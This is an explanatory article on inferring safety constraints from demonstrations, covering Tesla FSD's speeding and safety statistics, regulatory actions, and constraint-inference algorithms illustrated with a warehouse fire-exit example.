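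Five former employees told Reuters that clips of FSD regularly showed speeding, and that engineers and others further up treated it as a low priority. One labeler reported a car doing 60 mph in a 25 mph zone. Reuters did not see the videos, and Tesla did not respond to its detailed questions.

### Asking permission to exceed the limit

In its European filing, Tesla gives its view of how learned driving relates to written rules. According to the Finnish transport agency Traficom, the EU lets a manufacturer sell technology that conflicts with existing requirements if the manufacturer can demonstrate at least an equivalent level of safety. The requirements at issue come from UN Regulation 171, which covers systems that assist with steering and speed.

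Tesla writes that FSD learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans" and that respect for traffic rules and signals emerges from this learning. Because the system chooses its path by "continuous probabilistic optimization", Tesla calls it incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". The company asks for five exemptions, one of which would let the car exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to drive at an appropriate speed for the surrounding traffic.

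There is a reasonable argument for the request, though it applies mainly to motorways. A car that keeps to the limit while everyone else goes faster forces others to brake or overtake, which is also dangerous. On a street with children, the force of an impact depends on the car's own speed, however fast the other cars are going.

Tesla's evidence for this exemption is Study 8, an analysis of 708 randomly selected samples of European driving in which the system exceeded the detected limit. In 98% of what Tesla calls high-speed cases, the car drove no faster than the median speed of the traffic around it. In 99.9% of cases, it never drove faster than the fastest surrounding vehicle. Tesla concludes that the system "adjusts speed appropriately to match traffic flow".

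The figures support the second half of that sentence better than they support the word "appropriately". Every sample was over the limit by design, so the study can't show how often FSD speeds. It also compares the car with other drivers. If both the drivers who provided the training videos and the drivers around the car in the test tend to speed, a system that had learned to speed from the videos would do well. To find out whether FSD has learned the speed limit or only the speed of traffic, we would need to see how it drives when the two differ. We would also want to know whether it crashes more or less often when it follows the traffic.

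### The collision figures

Tesla has much stronger evidence on overall safety. FSD covered almost 2 billion miles in North America in 2025. Tesla reports that it had 69% fewer major collisions per mile on arterial roads, 50% fewer on urban collector roads and 40% fewer on local roads than manually driven Teslas with features such as automatic emergency braking. Compared with older Teslas without those features, the reductions away from highways were 71% to 90%. If a system breaks traffic rules and still crashes less than half as often, the rules it breaks may not matter much.

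Tesla cautions against reading the numbers this way. It separated the data by road type but couldn't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, all of which may affect when people switch FSD on. It therefore describes the comparisons as observational associations, "not as causal estimates from a randomized experiment".

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that on one type of road, people and FSD both have 1 collision per million miles in light traffic and 4 in heavy traffic. People drive half of their own miles in each, so their overall rate is 2.5. But they choose to use FSD mostly in light traffic, where it drives 90% of its miles, so its overall rate is 1.3. FSD then appears 48% safer, even though the two are equally safe in the same traffic.

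Selection of this kind can't easily explain the whole reduction. Even if nobody used FSD in heavy traffic, the reduction in this example would be only 60%. The 69% reduction on arterial roads would require a bigger gap between easy and hard conditions, some other bias, or a real benefit. Drivers could also bias the comparison in the other direction by switching FSD on in difficult conditions, but according to Reuters, research shows that people often avoid such systems in complicated traffic.

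Any benefit comes from FSD and an attentive driver together. If a driver grabs the wheel before FSD hits a pedestrian, the prevented collision doesn't count toward the collision rate, just as deaths prevented by intensive care don't appear in the pneumonia records. Tesla acknowledges that the driver's ability to take over contributes to the low rates. Those rates are fine for judging a product that requires a driver, but they can't show that the learned driving would be safe alone.

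Reuters found worse problems in the statistics that Tesla publishes for the American public. Tesla based its claim that FSD was ten times safer than human drivers on a comparison of its own airbag-deployment crashes with national crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, which are often milder. Using airbag crashes for both groups reduced the ratio to about three. Tesla also compared its cars, on average 4.1 years old, with a national fleet averaging 12.8 years. The European filing largely avoids this age gap when it compares FSD with other well-equipped Teslas. Senator Markey's office raised a separate concern in a letter: the crash data may leave out some of the most serious incidents, because Tesla reportedly received no data from several fatal crashes.

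There is less evidence from Europe. Tesla's engineers drove about 793,000 miles with FSD in eight European countries without a collision that Tesla attributes to the system, and the company also reports good results on fixed test routes. Having no such collisions in that distance is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as one in about 264,000 miles.

### What the regulators are investigating

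In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD, covering an estimated 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA's opening document, *ODI Resume* (2025), lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most involve cars running red lights or entering oncoming lanes.

Unlike the rolled stop sign, these incidents don't look much like bad habits learned from people. At least some of the cars apparently came to a complete stop at the red light and then drove into the intersection, which people rarely do. Several of the incidents also happened at a single intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. The system may have misread the signal. NHTSA doesn't mention training data, and much of its evidence is complaints it hasn't yet verified.

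NHTSA sent Tesla a detailed request for information in December 2025. Tesla asked for more time, saying in January that it still had 8,313 records to check by hand. The agency extended parts of the deadline to 23 February 2026. The investigation was still open in June 2026, according to a letter to transport ministers from the European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for road safety.

On 9 October 2026, NHTSA took up a second matter, a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists about 1,000 vehicles and no crashes. The petitioner supplied links to three videos. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) reports that, as of 13 October, the agency had not decided whether to grant the request for a full investigation.

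Even if the taxis do speed, there are at least two possible causes. They may have learned from people who speed near schools, or they may not have the correct limit. Claims Journal also carried a report that a Belgian safety group found FSD often misreads speed limits. In privately owned cars, a third possible cause is that the driver has told the car to go faster. To help separate these causes, Tesla could train a second version only on clips that keep to the limit, give both versions the correct limit, and see whether they still differ in speed.

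The driver's speed setting has caused the most trouble in Europe. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD in April 2026 after more than 18 months of assessment and testing. In its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW considers the system at least as safe as other assistance systems because it strictly monitors the driver. The approved version let drivers set a speed up to 50% above the limit. In September, ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called on EU governments to reject this function and another speed-related one.

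On 3 November, RDW approved changes that Tesla had requested, including a cut in the maximum speed margin from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The margin also returns to zero whenever the car starts, according to the Chinese news report *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (IT之家, 2026). So regulators and Tesla dealt with part of the speeding problem by putting a fixed numerical limit on a system that Tesla had called incompatible with deterministic rules.

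The same Chinese report counted ten EU member states that had approved the system. EU-wide approval needs at least 15, representing a large enough share of the population. As of 1 December 2026, the EU-wide vote had not taken place. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gives 15 December as a possible date and notes that the system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving.

### An audit checklist

An engineer can work through these checks before training starts, with the list of requirements in one hand and the recordings in the other.

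1. For each requirement, count the runs in which the demonstrator would have gained by breaking it. If there are none, stage the situation safely or write the rule by hand.
2. For each hazard that never appears, find out who or what kept it away, and whether they will still be there when the machine is working.
3. Measure how often demonstrators break each written rule, before anyone filters the data. Define a violation first, so that nobody can adjust the definition to suit the result.
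4. Keep the instructions given to the people who select the clips. Ask someone who didn't write them to review a random sample of what the selectors kept and what they threw away.
5. Look for emergency stops, near misses and recoveries among the discarded runs, and put back those in which the demonstrator responded well.
6. List what the demonstrators could see, hear or know that the machine's sensors don't record. Compare reaction times and braking distances too.
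7. Compare the times, places and conditions in the recordings with those in which the machine will work.
8. If accident rates are part of the evidence, find out who decided when to switch the machine on, and count the times a person stepped in.
9. Show any surprising pattern to someone who knows the work, as a doctor would have to see the rule about asthma.

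## Inferring the constraint from demonstrations

Once the recordings have passed these checks, an algorithm can turn them into a rule. Most constraint inference methods assume that a competent demonstrator who passes up reward is probably obeying a constraint. The more reward the demonstrator passes up, the stronger the evidence. The methods differ mainly in what information they require beforehand and in how they treat places with no evidence either way.

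### Which constraints make the recordings likely?

Scobee and Sastry look for the set of constraints that would make the recordings most probable. This requires a model of how people choose. They assume that a demonstrator usually takes high-reward routes but sometimes takes worse ones, with a probability that falls exponentially as the reward falls. If $R(\xi)$ is the total reward of a route $\xi$, and $C$ is a set of forbidden states and actions, then

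$$P(\xi \mid C)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)} & \text{if } \xi \text{ avoids everything in } C\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R(\xi)}$ over all the routes that $C$ still allows, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. For $N$ independent recordings $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_N$, none of which breaks $C$, the likelihood is

$$P(\xi_1,\dots,\xi_N \mid C)=\frac{1}{Z(C)^N}\prod_{i=1}^{N}e^{R(\xi_i)}$$

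The product depends only on the recordings, so the algorithm can raise the likelihood only by shrinking $Z(C)$, which it does by forbidding routes that nobody took. Forbidding a high-reward route shrinks $Z(C)$ a lot, while forbidding a low-reward one hardly changes it.

The algorithm builds up the set one constraint at a time:

1. Start with no constraints. For each state, action and feature of the surroundings (such as "wet"), calculate the share of runs that would include it under the model.
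2. Rule out every candidate that appears in a recording. Forbid the remaining candidate with the largest share.
3. Recalculate the shares and repeat. Stop when the best remaining candidate improves the fit by less than a chosen threshold.

The improvement from replacing $C$ with a larger set $C'$ is $\ln Z(C)-\ln Z(C')$ for each recorded run. Scobee and Sastry used a threshold of 0.1 for their main results.

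The algorithm returns a list of forbidden states, actions and features that a person can read. It needs the reward, a model of what each action does, and recordings that contain no violations. The formula is exact only if actions have predictable results.

### The warehouse in numbers

We can apply this to a slightly modified warehouse example, in which one dry aisle is longer than the other and the operators use both. Route A crosses the wet floor and has length 2. Routes B and C are the dry aisles, with lengths 3 and 4. Route D goes out through the fire exit and has length 8. The reward is minus the length, so the probability of each route is proportional to $e^{-\text{length}}$. The operators record ten runs, all on B or C.

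| Route | Length | Probability with no constraint | After forbidding A | After forbidding A and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, wet floor | 2 | 66.4% | 0 | 0 |
| B, dry aisle | 3 | 24.4% | 72.7% | 73.1% |
| C, longer dry aisle | 4 | 9.0% | 26.8% | 26.9% |
| D, fire exit | 8 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0 |

Forbidding A reduces $Z$ from 0.2038 to 0.0684. The likelihood of the ten recordings rises by a factor of

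$$\left(\frac{0.2038}{0.0684}\right)^{10}\approx 55{,}000$$

Forbidding D as well reduces $Z$ only from 0.0684 to 0.0681, which raises the likelihood by a factor of about 1.05. The improvement per run is 1.09 for the first constraint and 0.005 for the second. With a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm learns the rule about the wet floor and stops without learning the one about the fire exit.

This omission does no harm while the robot keeps its present job. Suppose the managers want it to take boxes to a van parked in the yard. The shortest route is then through the fire exit, with length 2, while the routes along the dry aisles and through the main gate have lengths 5 and 6. The learned constraint still correctly rules out the wet floor, but a robot that maximizes reward will go through the fire exit every time.

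In this example, the managers could solve this by lowering the threshold below 0.005, because the operators happened to use both dry aisles. If the operators had used only B out of habit, then after the ban on A, forbidding C would raise the likelihood about 23 times, an improvement of 0.31 per run. The algorithm would forbid C, which is safe, long before it got to the fire exit, so no threshold would produce the fire-exit rule without also forbidding C.

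More recordings wouldn't help much either. In 10,000 runs without route A, the model predicts about 49 trips through the fire exit, so seeing none would make the ban far more likely. But the stopping rule uses the improvement per run, which stays at 0.005. Even without that rule, the evidence would depend on the model's predicted rate being accurate. Real operators might never choose a route more than twice as long as the alternatives, whether or not they cared about fire exits.

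### Why the algorithm prefers a short list

Scobee and Sastry need some preference for small sets of constraints, because otherwise the likelihood would be highest for the set that forbids everything missing from the recordings. They suggest limiting the candidates to a library of plausible constraints or penalizing large sets, but they add constraints one by one because searching all combinations quickly becomes impractical. After any number of steps, the constraints chosen this way rule out at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

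A short list is also easier for people to check and leaves the robot free to do its job. But a constraint gets onto the list because of the reward it explains, regardless of the harm it prevents. The rule about the fire exit explains almost no reward, although breaking it could kill people. So a stronger preference for short lists leads to fewer over-restrictions but more omissions.

Scobee and Sastry saw both effects. In a simulated 9-by-9 grid, a program moved from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. One of the true constraints forbade diagonal moves up and to the left. The algorithm missed it even with 100 demonstrations, because such moves would rarely have been worthwhile even if allowed. Lower thresholds led to more false constraints, especially with few demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the inferred constraints could fit the demonstrations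 closely even though many were false.

They also tried the algorithm on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm correctly placed an obstacle in the middle of the room, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and marked three squares that were clear. A lower threshold might have filled in the missing squares, at the risk of marking more clear ones. The missed squares did little harm here because the constraints the algorithm did find already made people unlikely to reach them, but that wouldn't be true of someone starting from a different corner of the room.

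### A neural network instead of a list

Considering each state and action separately works for a small grid but not for a robot whose position and speed vary continuously. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) keeps the same likelihood but replaces the list with a neural network $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$, whose output is close to 0 for a forbidden action and close to 1 for an allowed one. Multiplying the outputs at every step of a run $\tau$ gives the run's score $\zeta_\theta(\tau)$, so one forbidden step brings the score close to 0.

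For any run $\tau$, let $g(\tau)$ be the change in the network's weights $\theta$ that raises the logarithm of the run's score fastest. Training adjusts the weights in the direction

$$\bar g_{\text{demonstrations}}\;-\;\bar g_{\text{policy}}$$

where the first term is the average of $g$ over the demonstrations and the second is its average over runs by the policy that the algorithm has trained so far. The first term makes the network more permissive along the demonstrated runs. The second makes it stricter along the policy's own runs. Where the two kinds of run coincide, the terms cancel.

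The algorithm trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraint, then compares that policy's runs with the demonstrations, updates the network, and repeats. Retraining the policy is slow, so the algorithm makes several updates with the same runs, reweighting them as the constraint changes. A penalty on low outputs pushes the network toward forbidding as little as possible, which preserves the preference for a short list.

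In the warehouse, the first policy would cross the wet floor. The demonstrations don't, so the network would learn to forbid it. The next policy would take a dry aisle like the operators, so the network would learn little more. Hardly any of the policies' runs or the demonstrations would go through the fire exit. The network would still output a number for it, but the number would depend mostly on how the network generalized from other places. With a list, an engineer can at least see that the fire exit is missing.

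The algorithm no longer needs a model of what each action does, only a simulator to practise in. Anwar and colleagues tested it on two simulated robots, the Half-Cheetah and the four-legged Ant. Both had to stay in front of a certain line, and both learned to do about as well as the expert.

Anwar and colleagues then applied the Ant's learned constraint to two other robots: a simple one that earned reward by moving in a circle, and an Ant with two disabled legs. Both again reached the expert's level. The new robots also never violated the constraints produced by two simpler methods, but those constraints forbade so much that the robots earned even less reward than robots trained with no constraint, whose runs ended at their first violation. One of these simpler methods had matched the expert on the original task, where forbidding too much did no visible harm.

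The transfer to the circling robot also needed some human help. The researchers retrained the network using only the Ant's position, because the two robots had little else in common. The rule could therefore depend only on where the robot was, and not on details such as the angle of a leg.

### One constraint, many tasks

Kim and colleagues describe the learning process as a game between a policy and a constraint. Write $J(\pi,f)$ for the average total of a quantity $f$ over a run of policy $\pi$. With a demonstrator $\pi_E$, a reward $r$, a candidate cost $c$ and a weight $\lambda$ on that cost, the game is

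$$\max_{c}\;\max_{\lambda>0}\;\min_{\pi}\;\big[J(\pi_E,\,r-\lambda c)-J(\pi,\,r-\lambda c)\big]$$

The algorithm learns the constraint through a game between a policy and a cost function. In each round, it trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible without incurring more of the current cost than the demonstrator did. It then chooses a new cost function that rates all the policies so far as worse than the demonstrator, with a penalty to keep the choice stable. At the end, it returns the cost function that performed best on held-out data.

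The demonstrator has to be safe but doesn't have to be optimal. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to the expert's actions, the algorithm no longer recovered the exact constraint, but the resulting policy was as safe as the expert and got more reward.

A single task still gives too little information. Training usually leaves the policy somewhat random, so it occasionally visits every place it can reach. The algorithm can therefore always widen the gap by forbidding whatever the demonstrator didn't do. Kim and colleagues solve this with demonstrations of several tasks that have different rewards but share one constraint. They add up the gaps over all the tasks and consider only costs under which every demonstrator counts as safe. If a demonstrator crosses a spot in one task, the algorithm can't easily forbid that spot in the others.

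They tested this in a maze where the simulated Ant could walk through the walls but incurred a cost for doing so. There were ten tasks, each with a start on the left and a goal on the right. From demonstrations of one task, the algorithm inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a separate constraint for each task and then taking their average or maximum didn't work either. Learning one constraint from all ten tasks together recovered approximately the right walls.

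Extra tasks could correct both errors in the warehouse. If some deliveries require the second dry aisle, the recordings will show that it is allowed. If the operators also record deliveries to the van in the yard, they will go the long way through the main gate. With the lengths above and the wet floor already forbidden, adding a ban on the fire exit would make ten such runs about 900 billion times more likely, though the same ban had no effect on the first set of recordings.

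But someone has to think of recording deliveries to the yard before the managers need any, and the managers' list of requirements helps with that. The managers also have to check that the rule is the same for every job. If the robot may use the fire exit in an evacuation but not for deliveries, treating both as demonstrations of one constraint would make the exit look safe.

### When nobody knows the reward

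The methods described so far need the reward for each task, but a recording of a driver seldom shows whether she was trying to save time, save fuel or give her passengers a smooth ride. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that every demonstrator is safe and that any mixture of safe behaviours is also safe, and doesn't try to infer the reward.

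Their method has three steps:

1. Describe each demonstrated policy by the averages of a few chosen features, such as speed and distance from other cars. This turns each policy into a point in space.
2. Draw the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. Each flat side of this shape becomes a cost with a limit.
3. Given a new task, train a policy to maximize its reward while staying inside the shape.

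The second step works because each true constraint limits an average cost, which the researchers assume is a weighted sum of the features. If two policies are within such a limit, so is every mixture of them. The method returns a set of costs and limits that engineers can use with any new reward, with safety guaranteed under these assumptions.

The choice of features matters a great deal. Suppose one safe driver always goes fast and leaves a large gap, while another always goes slowly and leaves a small one. A third driver spends half the time going fast with a small gap and the other half going slowly with a large one. Her average speed and gap are halfway between those of the other two, so she falls inside the shape, even though she spends half her time tailgating at speed. The assumption fails here because the danger comes from combining high speed with a small gap, which no weighted sum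 of speed and gap can measure. The engineers would have to include the combination as a separate feature, so they would need to know about the danger in advance.

If the features are the share of runs on each route, the method would allow only mixtures of B and C in the warehouse. It would forbid the fire exit without any evidence of a rule about it, and it would also forbid C if the operators had used only B. Kim and colleagues object that a robot limited to replaying old behaviour can't generalize meaningfully and may do very badly on a new task. Lindner and colleagues in effect reply with a proof that no larger set of behaviours is certain to be safe without further assumptions.

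Their experiments suggest that the objection is too strong, at least with well-chosen features. At a simulated four-way junction, the researchers learned constraints from cars turning left or right, then used them to train a car to go straight on. With about 200 demonstrations, the trained car drove safely and earned high rewards. Cars trained with methods that inferred a reward usually avoided crashes but didn't keep to speed limits or safe distances. With fewer demonstrations, the program sometimes couldn't find any policy inside the shape. The researchers then used a default policy of waiting before the junction, which was safe but earned no reward.

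### Learning caution without a constraint

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, February 2026) presents SafeQIL, a method that does not infer an explicit constraint. SafeQIL builds on Q-learning, in which a program estimates the total future reward, or *Q-value*, of each action in each state.

SafeQIL trains a second network to estimate how likely a state is to have come from the demonstrations, and it penalizes less familiar states more heavily. It also discourages the Q-value in an unfamiliar state from rising above the value of a similar demonstrated state. This keeps the robot from leaving familiar states to pursue a large but untested reward, while the penalty encourages it to return to them.

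Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four simulated tasks. For each task, a person controlled the robot by keyboard and recorded 40 runs with no safety cost. They compared SafeQIL with the method by Anwar and colleagues (ICRL), a variant that estimates a probability distribution over constraints (VICRL), an imitation method, and ordinary training without safety data. The table gives the average safety cost per run, with the reward in brackets. They ran ICRL with two settings, and the table shows whichever had the lower cost.

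| Task | SafeQIL | ICRL | VICRL | Imitation | No safety data | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal past obstacles | 34.2 (5.3) | 42.8 (−0.5) | 63.0 (21.9) | 44.8 (7.2) | 49.2 (27.5) | 0 (11.4) |
| Circle inside a boundary | 29.3 (27.1) | 34.1 (8.2) | 5.5 (26.3) | 34.0 (11.9) | 392.2 (58.8) | 0 (24.3) |
| Press buttons | 70.1 (−3.8) | 145.9 (−15.8) | 34.7 (−14.1) | 98.2 (0.1) | 299.3 (19.5) | 0 (14.1) |
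| Push an object | 57.2 (−0.6) | 178.8 (1.2) | 55.8 (−9.1) | 88.0 (0.8) | 245.4 (1.5) | 0 (7.5) |

SafeQIL reduced the cost on every task by between 30% and 92% compared with training without safety data. It consistently had lower costs than ICRL, one of the two methods that infer constraints. The other, VICRL, had a lower average cost than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, which contradicts Papadopoulos and Vouros's conclusion that SafeQIL consistently has lower costs than both. On two of those three tasks, VICRL's reward was much worse, so SafeQIL arguably made the better compromise there. The researchers trained each method only three times per task, and the results varied widely. VICRL's average of 55.8 on the pushing task has a standard deviation of 71.

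No method came close to the person, who completed every task at no cost. On the two hardest tasks, SafeQIL's reward was below zero.

SafeQIL generally did worse with more demonstrations. On the pushing task, its cost was 57 with the original 40 recordings, 58 with twice as many, 100 with four times as many and 77 with eight times as many. The researchers suspect, but didn't test, that the person's way of solving the tasks drifted over several days of recording, so the data paired similar situations with conflicting actions. If they are right, varied demonstrations help only when the algorithm can tell why they vary, as it can when each set of recordings comes with its own task and reward.

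A robot trained this way would probably avoid the fire exit because no recorded demonstration goes near it. It would avoid an unused dry aisle for the same reason. Its caution would be part of its estimate of future reward for one task, so the managers would have no separate rule to read, correct or apply to deliveries in the yard.

### Inventing the runs that nobody took

Zhang and colleagues returned to explicit constraints in October 2026 with Counterfactual KKT. Earlier methods learn what to forbid by comparing demonstrations with simulated or recorded runs that may be unsafe. Counterfactual KKT learns its constraint from safe demonstrations alone.

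The first is where the demonstrator stopped. A car that earns more reward the faster it goes, but holds steady at exactly 100 km/h, is probably up against a limit. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which the best solution to a constrained problem normally has to satisfy, make this precise. Leaving out the terms for how the machine moves, they are

$$\nabla r=\lambda\,\nabla c,\qquad \lambda\ge 0,\qquad c\le 0,\qquad \lambda c=0$$

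The first equation means that where the reward is still rising, a constraint must oppose the increase with strength $\lambda$. The last one means that $\lambda$ can be nonzero only at the constraint's boundary, where $c=0$. Training favours constraints that nearly satisfy these conditions along the demonstrations.

The second source is a set of invented runs. The program learns from the demonstrations how the machine responds to each action. It then takes a stretch of 24 recorded steps, changes the actions at random in 64 ways, and predicts where each version would lead. It keeps the versions whose predicted reward, including an estimate of the reward after the 24 steps, is higher than that of the demonstrator's own actions.

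If the demonstrator was perfect and the predictions were exact, every run that the program keeps would have to violate a constraint somewhere, because otherwise the demonstrator could have taken that run and earned more. The program therefore trains the constraint to assign these runs a high cost. Chou and colleagues searched for better alternatives in the same way in 2018, but they computed movements from known equations, while this program predicts them with a learned model.

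Neither condition holds exactly in practice, so Zhang and colleagues checked the invented runs against the true constraints. On five simulated robots, between 92% and 100% of the runs that the program kept contained at least one real violation. The length of the runs mattered. For example, the Half-Cheetah's constraint concerns its position, which changes slowly. None of its invented runs broke the constraint on the first step, but 83% were breaking it by the last step.

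The main comparison was with ICSDICE, which also learns a constraint without further practice but needs a second set of recordings that may include violations. In four simple mazes, the researchers scored each method by dividing the overlap between the learned and true forbidden areas by the total area they covered together, so a perfect match scores 1. Counterfactual KKT averaged 0.71 and ICSDICE averaged 0.43. The table shows the results for the five robots. Violations are the average number of unsafe steps in a 1,000-step run. The last two columns give the share of steps in a separate set of recordings that the true and learned constraints allow.

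| Robot and what the constraint forbids | Violations, ICSDICE | Violations, Counterfactual KKT | Allowed by the true constraint | Allowed by the learned constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant: moving forward too fast | 87.5 | 2.8 | 77% | 68% |
| Ant: moving four of its joints too fast | 82.3 | 15.3 | 63% | 53% |
| Hopper: bending its foot too far | 110.6 | 17.6 | 45% | 24% |
| Half-Cheetah: going behind a line | 83.0 | 54.3 | 51% | 36% |
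| Walker: moving forward too fast | 170.1 | 74.3 | 26% | 20% |

The improvement over ICSDICE ranges from 35% to 97%. However, the learned constraint allowed too few steps on every robot, and every robot still broke the true constraint. A constraint can be too strict overall and still miss some unsafe states. The hopper's constraint is the clearest example. Given a random safe state and a random unsafe state, it assigned the higher cost to the unsafe one only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

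Zhang and colleagues also tried each source of evidence alone. With only the KKT conditions, the constraint was too permissive on four of the five robots. For the first Ant task, it allowed 99% of the recorded steps, when only 77% were safe. With only the invented runs, it forbade every step on all five robots. The program needs both sources to place the boundary, because the demonstrations show where behaviour is acceptable and the invented runs show where it may not be.

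The method still relies on strong assumptions. The demonstrations must be safe and close to optimal, and the learned model must predict well in places the demonstrator didn't visit. The program also needs the reward as a formula. When the researchers replaced the formula with a network trained to predict the reward, violations rose to roughly two to six times as many across all five robots. Training the network to match the slope of the true reward as well made the increase smaller, but that requires the formula the network was meant to replace.

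The claim that no unsafe data is needed also applies only to learning the constraint. To train the robots in the table, the researchers used the benchmark's second set of recordings, which included some with violations, and filtered it through the learned constraint. A company that had only safe recordings would need another way to train its robot.

Knowing the form of the constraint in advance makes the problem much easier. Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler version of their method in which the Half-Cheetah was known to have to stay in front of a line, and only the line's position had to be estimated. From a single demonstration, the method placed the line at −2.98, when the true position was −3. For the Ant, whose demonstration was further from optimal, the same approach placed the line at −2.05, ruling out nearly one unit of safe ground.

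Counterfactual KKT would still miss the fire exit in the warehouse's original task. The program keeps an invented run only if it would earn more reward than the operator's run, and a trip through the yard would earn less. To generate evidence about the exit, the program would need a recording of a job in which taking a shortcut through the exit would have earned more reward.

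## What demonstrations can and cannot determine

The operators can reveal the rule about the fire exit by recording a different job. Other gaps would remain even if they recorded the same job forever and the algorithm made no mistakes. Engineers who don't know which gaps these are will try to close them by collecting more of the same data.

### A rule or a price?

Suppose an operator can send each delivery by a slow route or a fast one, and takes the fast one 75% of the time. Assume, as Scobee and Sastry do, that the probability of a choice grows exponentially with its reward. There are then at least two explanations:

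- The fast route is worth 1.10 more than the slow one, and there is no rule.
- The fast route is worth 2 more, and a rule limits it to 75% of deliveries.

A value of 5 or 50 would fit the recordings as well as 2, since the operator would still run into the limit. The numbers come from a small example in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023), which proves that this kind of ambiguity arises whenever a demonstrator is right up against a limit. If the managers scrap the limit, the operator will carry on as before under the first explanation, but will use the fast route 88% of the time under the second. Recordings made under the limit cannot show which explanation is right, however many there are.

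For this reason, as Liu and colleagues explain, constraint inference algorithms generally assume that the reward is observable. If the engineers correctly enter a difference of 2, only the second explanation fits. But if they enter 1.10 when the true difference is 2, the learned rule omits the limit. If they enter 2 when the true difference is 1.10, the algorithm infers a limit that nobody was following.

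Even with the right reward, the data can't show whether a demonstrator is obeying a rule or avoiding a penalty. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) proved that some constraint inference is equivalent to reward inference. The game that Kim and colleagues described involves a cost, a weight on that cost and a policy. The weight is unnecessary if the algorithm can scale the cost freely, because a cost of 3 with a weight of 0.5 has the same effect as a cost of 1.5 with a weight of 1. The algorithm then only has to find a cost $c$ such that $r-c$ explains the demonstrations. If rewards and costs are weighted sums of the same features, an ordinary reward inference algorithm can do this.

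In tests on five simulated robots, plain reward inference led to fewer violations than a standard constraint inference method, and the difference was statistically significant on three of the four summary measures. An improved version also earned significantly more reward on all four. The two methods used different training algorithms, which may explain part of the difference, but the added complexity of constraint inference evidently didn't help much.

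Hugessen and colleagues say that nothing is lost when the robot moves to a new task, because engineers can keep the learned cost function as a constraint and find a new weight for it. This deals with the earlier case of the robot that learned a penalty of 1.5 and then went through the forbidden spot when the detour got longer. But the recordings don't establish that the spot is banned, because a demonstrator who only mildly disliked it would have left the same ones. The engineers decide to treat the penalty as a ban.

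### Moving a learned reward somewhere new

Rewards are ambiguous even when there are no constraints, which complicates learning the reward and the constraint together. Suppose a robot gains 5 for moving into a doorway and loses 5 for moving out again. Over a whole trip the two cancel, so the robot picks the same routes as it would without them. This is an example of *potential shaping*. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour determines a reward only up to changes of this kind, "regardless of how rich the data is".

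The bonus is harmless until the door jams. Then the robot pushes, stays where it is, collects 5 and pushes again.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour studied the case where the constraints are known and the reward isn't. They asked when every reward that fits the demonstrations would lead to the same behaviour, even if actions have slightly different effects and the limits change to any other values. They proved that this happens only if the demonstrations determine the reward up to an added constant, which they never do if the algorithm may consider any reward at all.

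The engineers can solve this by restricting the reward to a weighted sum of chosen features. Put the features in the columns of a matrix $\Phi$. Let $\Xi$ be a matrix whose columns generate all the doorway-style bonuses, together with the known constraint costs. The demonstrations then determine the reward exactly if

$$\operatorname{rank}[\Phi,\Xi]=\operatorname{rank}\Phi+\operatorname{rank}\Xi$$

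The features must not combine to reproduce a doorway bonus or a constraint cost. Engineers can check this in advance only if they know the constraints and how actions affect the machine.

The researchers tested this on a grid of 36 squares, with rewards on two squares and limits on how often the robot could visit two rectangular areas. They gave the algorithms the expert's exact behaviour, which is equivalent to unlimited recordings. The table shows how far each learned reward fell short of the expert's score, first with the limits in place and then without them.

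| What the algorithm assumed | Shortfall with limits | Shortfall without limits |
|---|---|---|
| Limits known, rewards only on edge squares | about 0 | about 0 |
| Limits known, rewards on any square | about 0 | 0.002 |
| No limits, rewards only on edge squares | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| No limits, rewards on any square | 0.01 | 0.59 |

Restricting rewards to edge squares satisfies the rank condition, but the guarantee also requires that the algorithm be given the limits, so only the first row is covered. The last row is the most worrying, because its algorithm nearly matched the expert under the original limits but did worst without them. It had built the limits into the reward, so it still avoided places it no longer needed to avoid.

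*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023) used a similar restriction to infer a task reward and a constraint together. In one task, a robot has to carry an object on a tray without letting it tilt more than 15°. The engineers let the task reward depend only on the positions of the tray and the goal. The algorithm explains as much of the behaviour as it can with that reward and treats the rest as a constraint. Across three simulated tasks, its success rate in new situations was up to 72% higher than that of the next best method. The approach depends on the engineers knowing which features belong to the task. If a demonstrator always carries the tray slightly to the left out of habit, the algorithm may learn that habit as part of the constraint.

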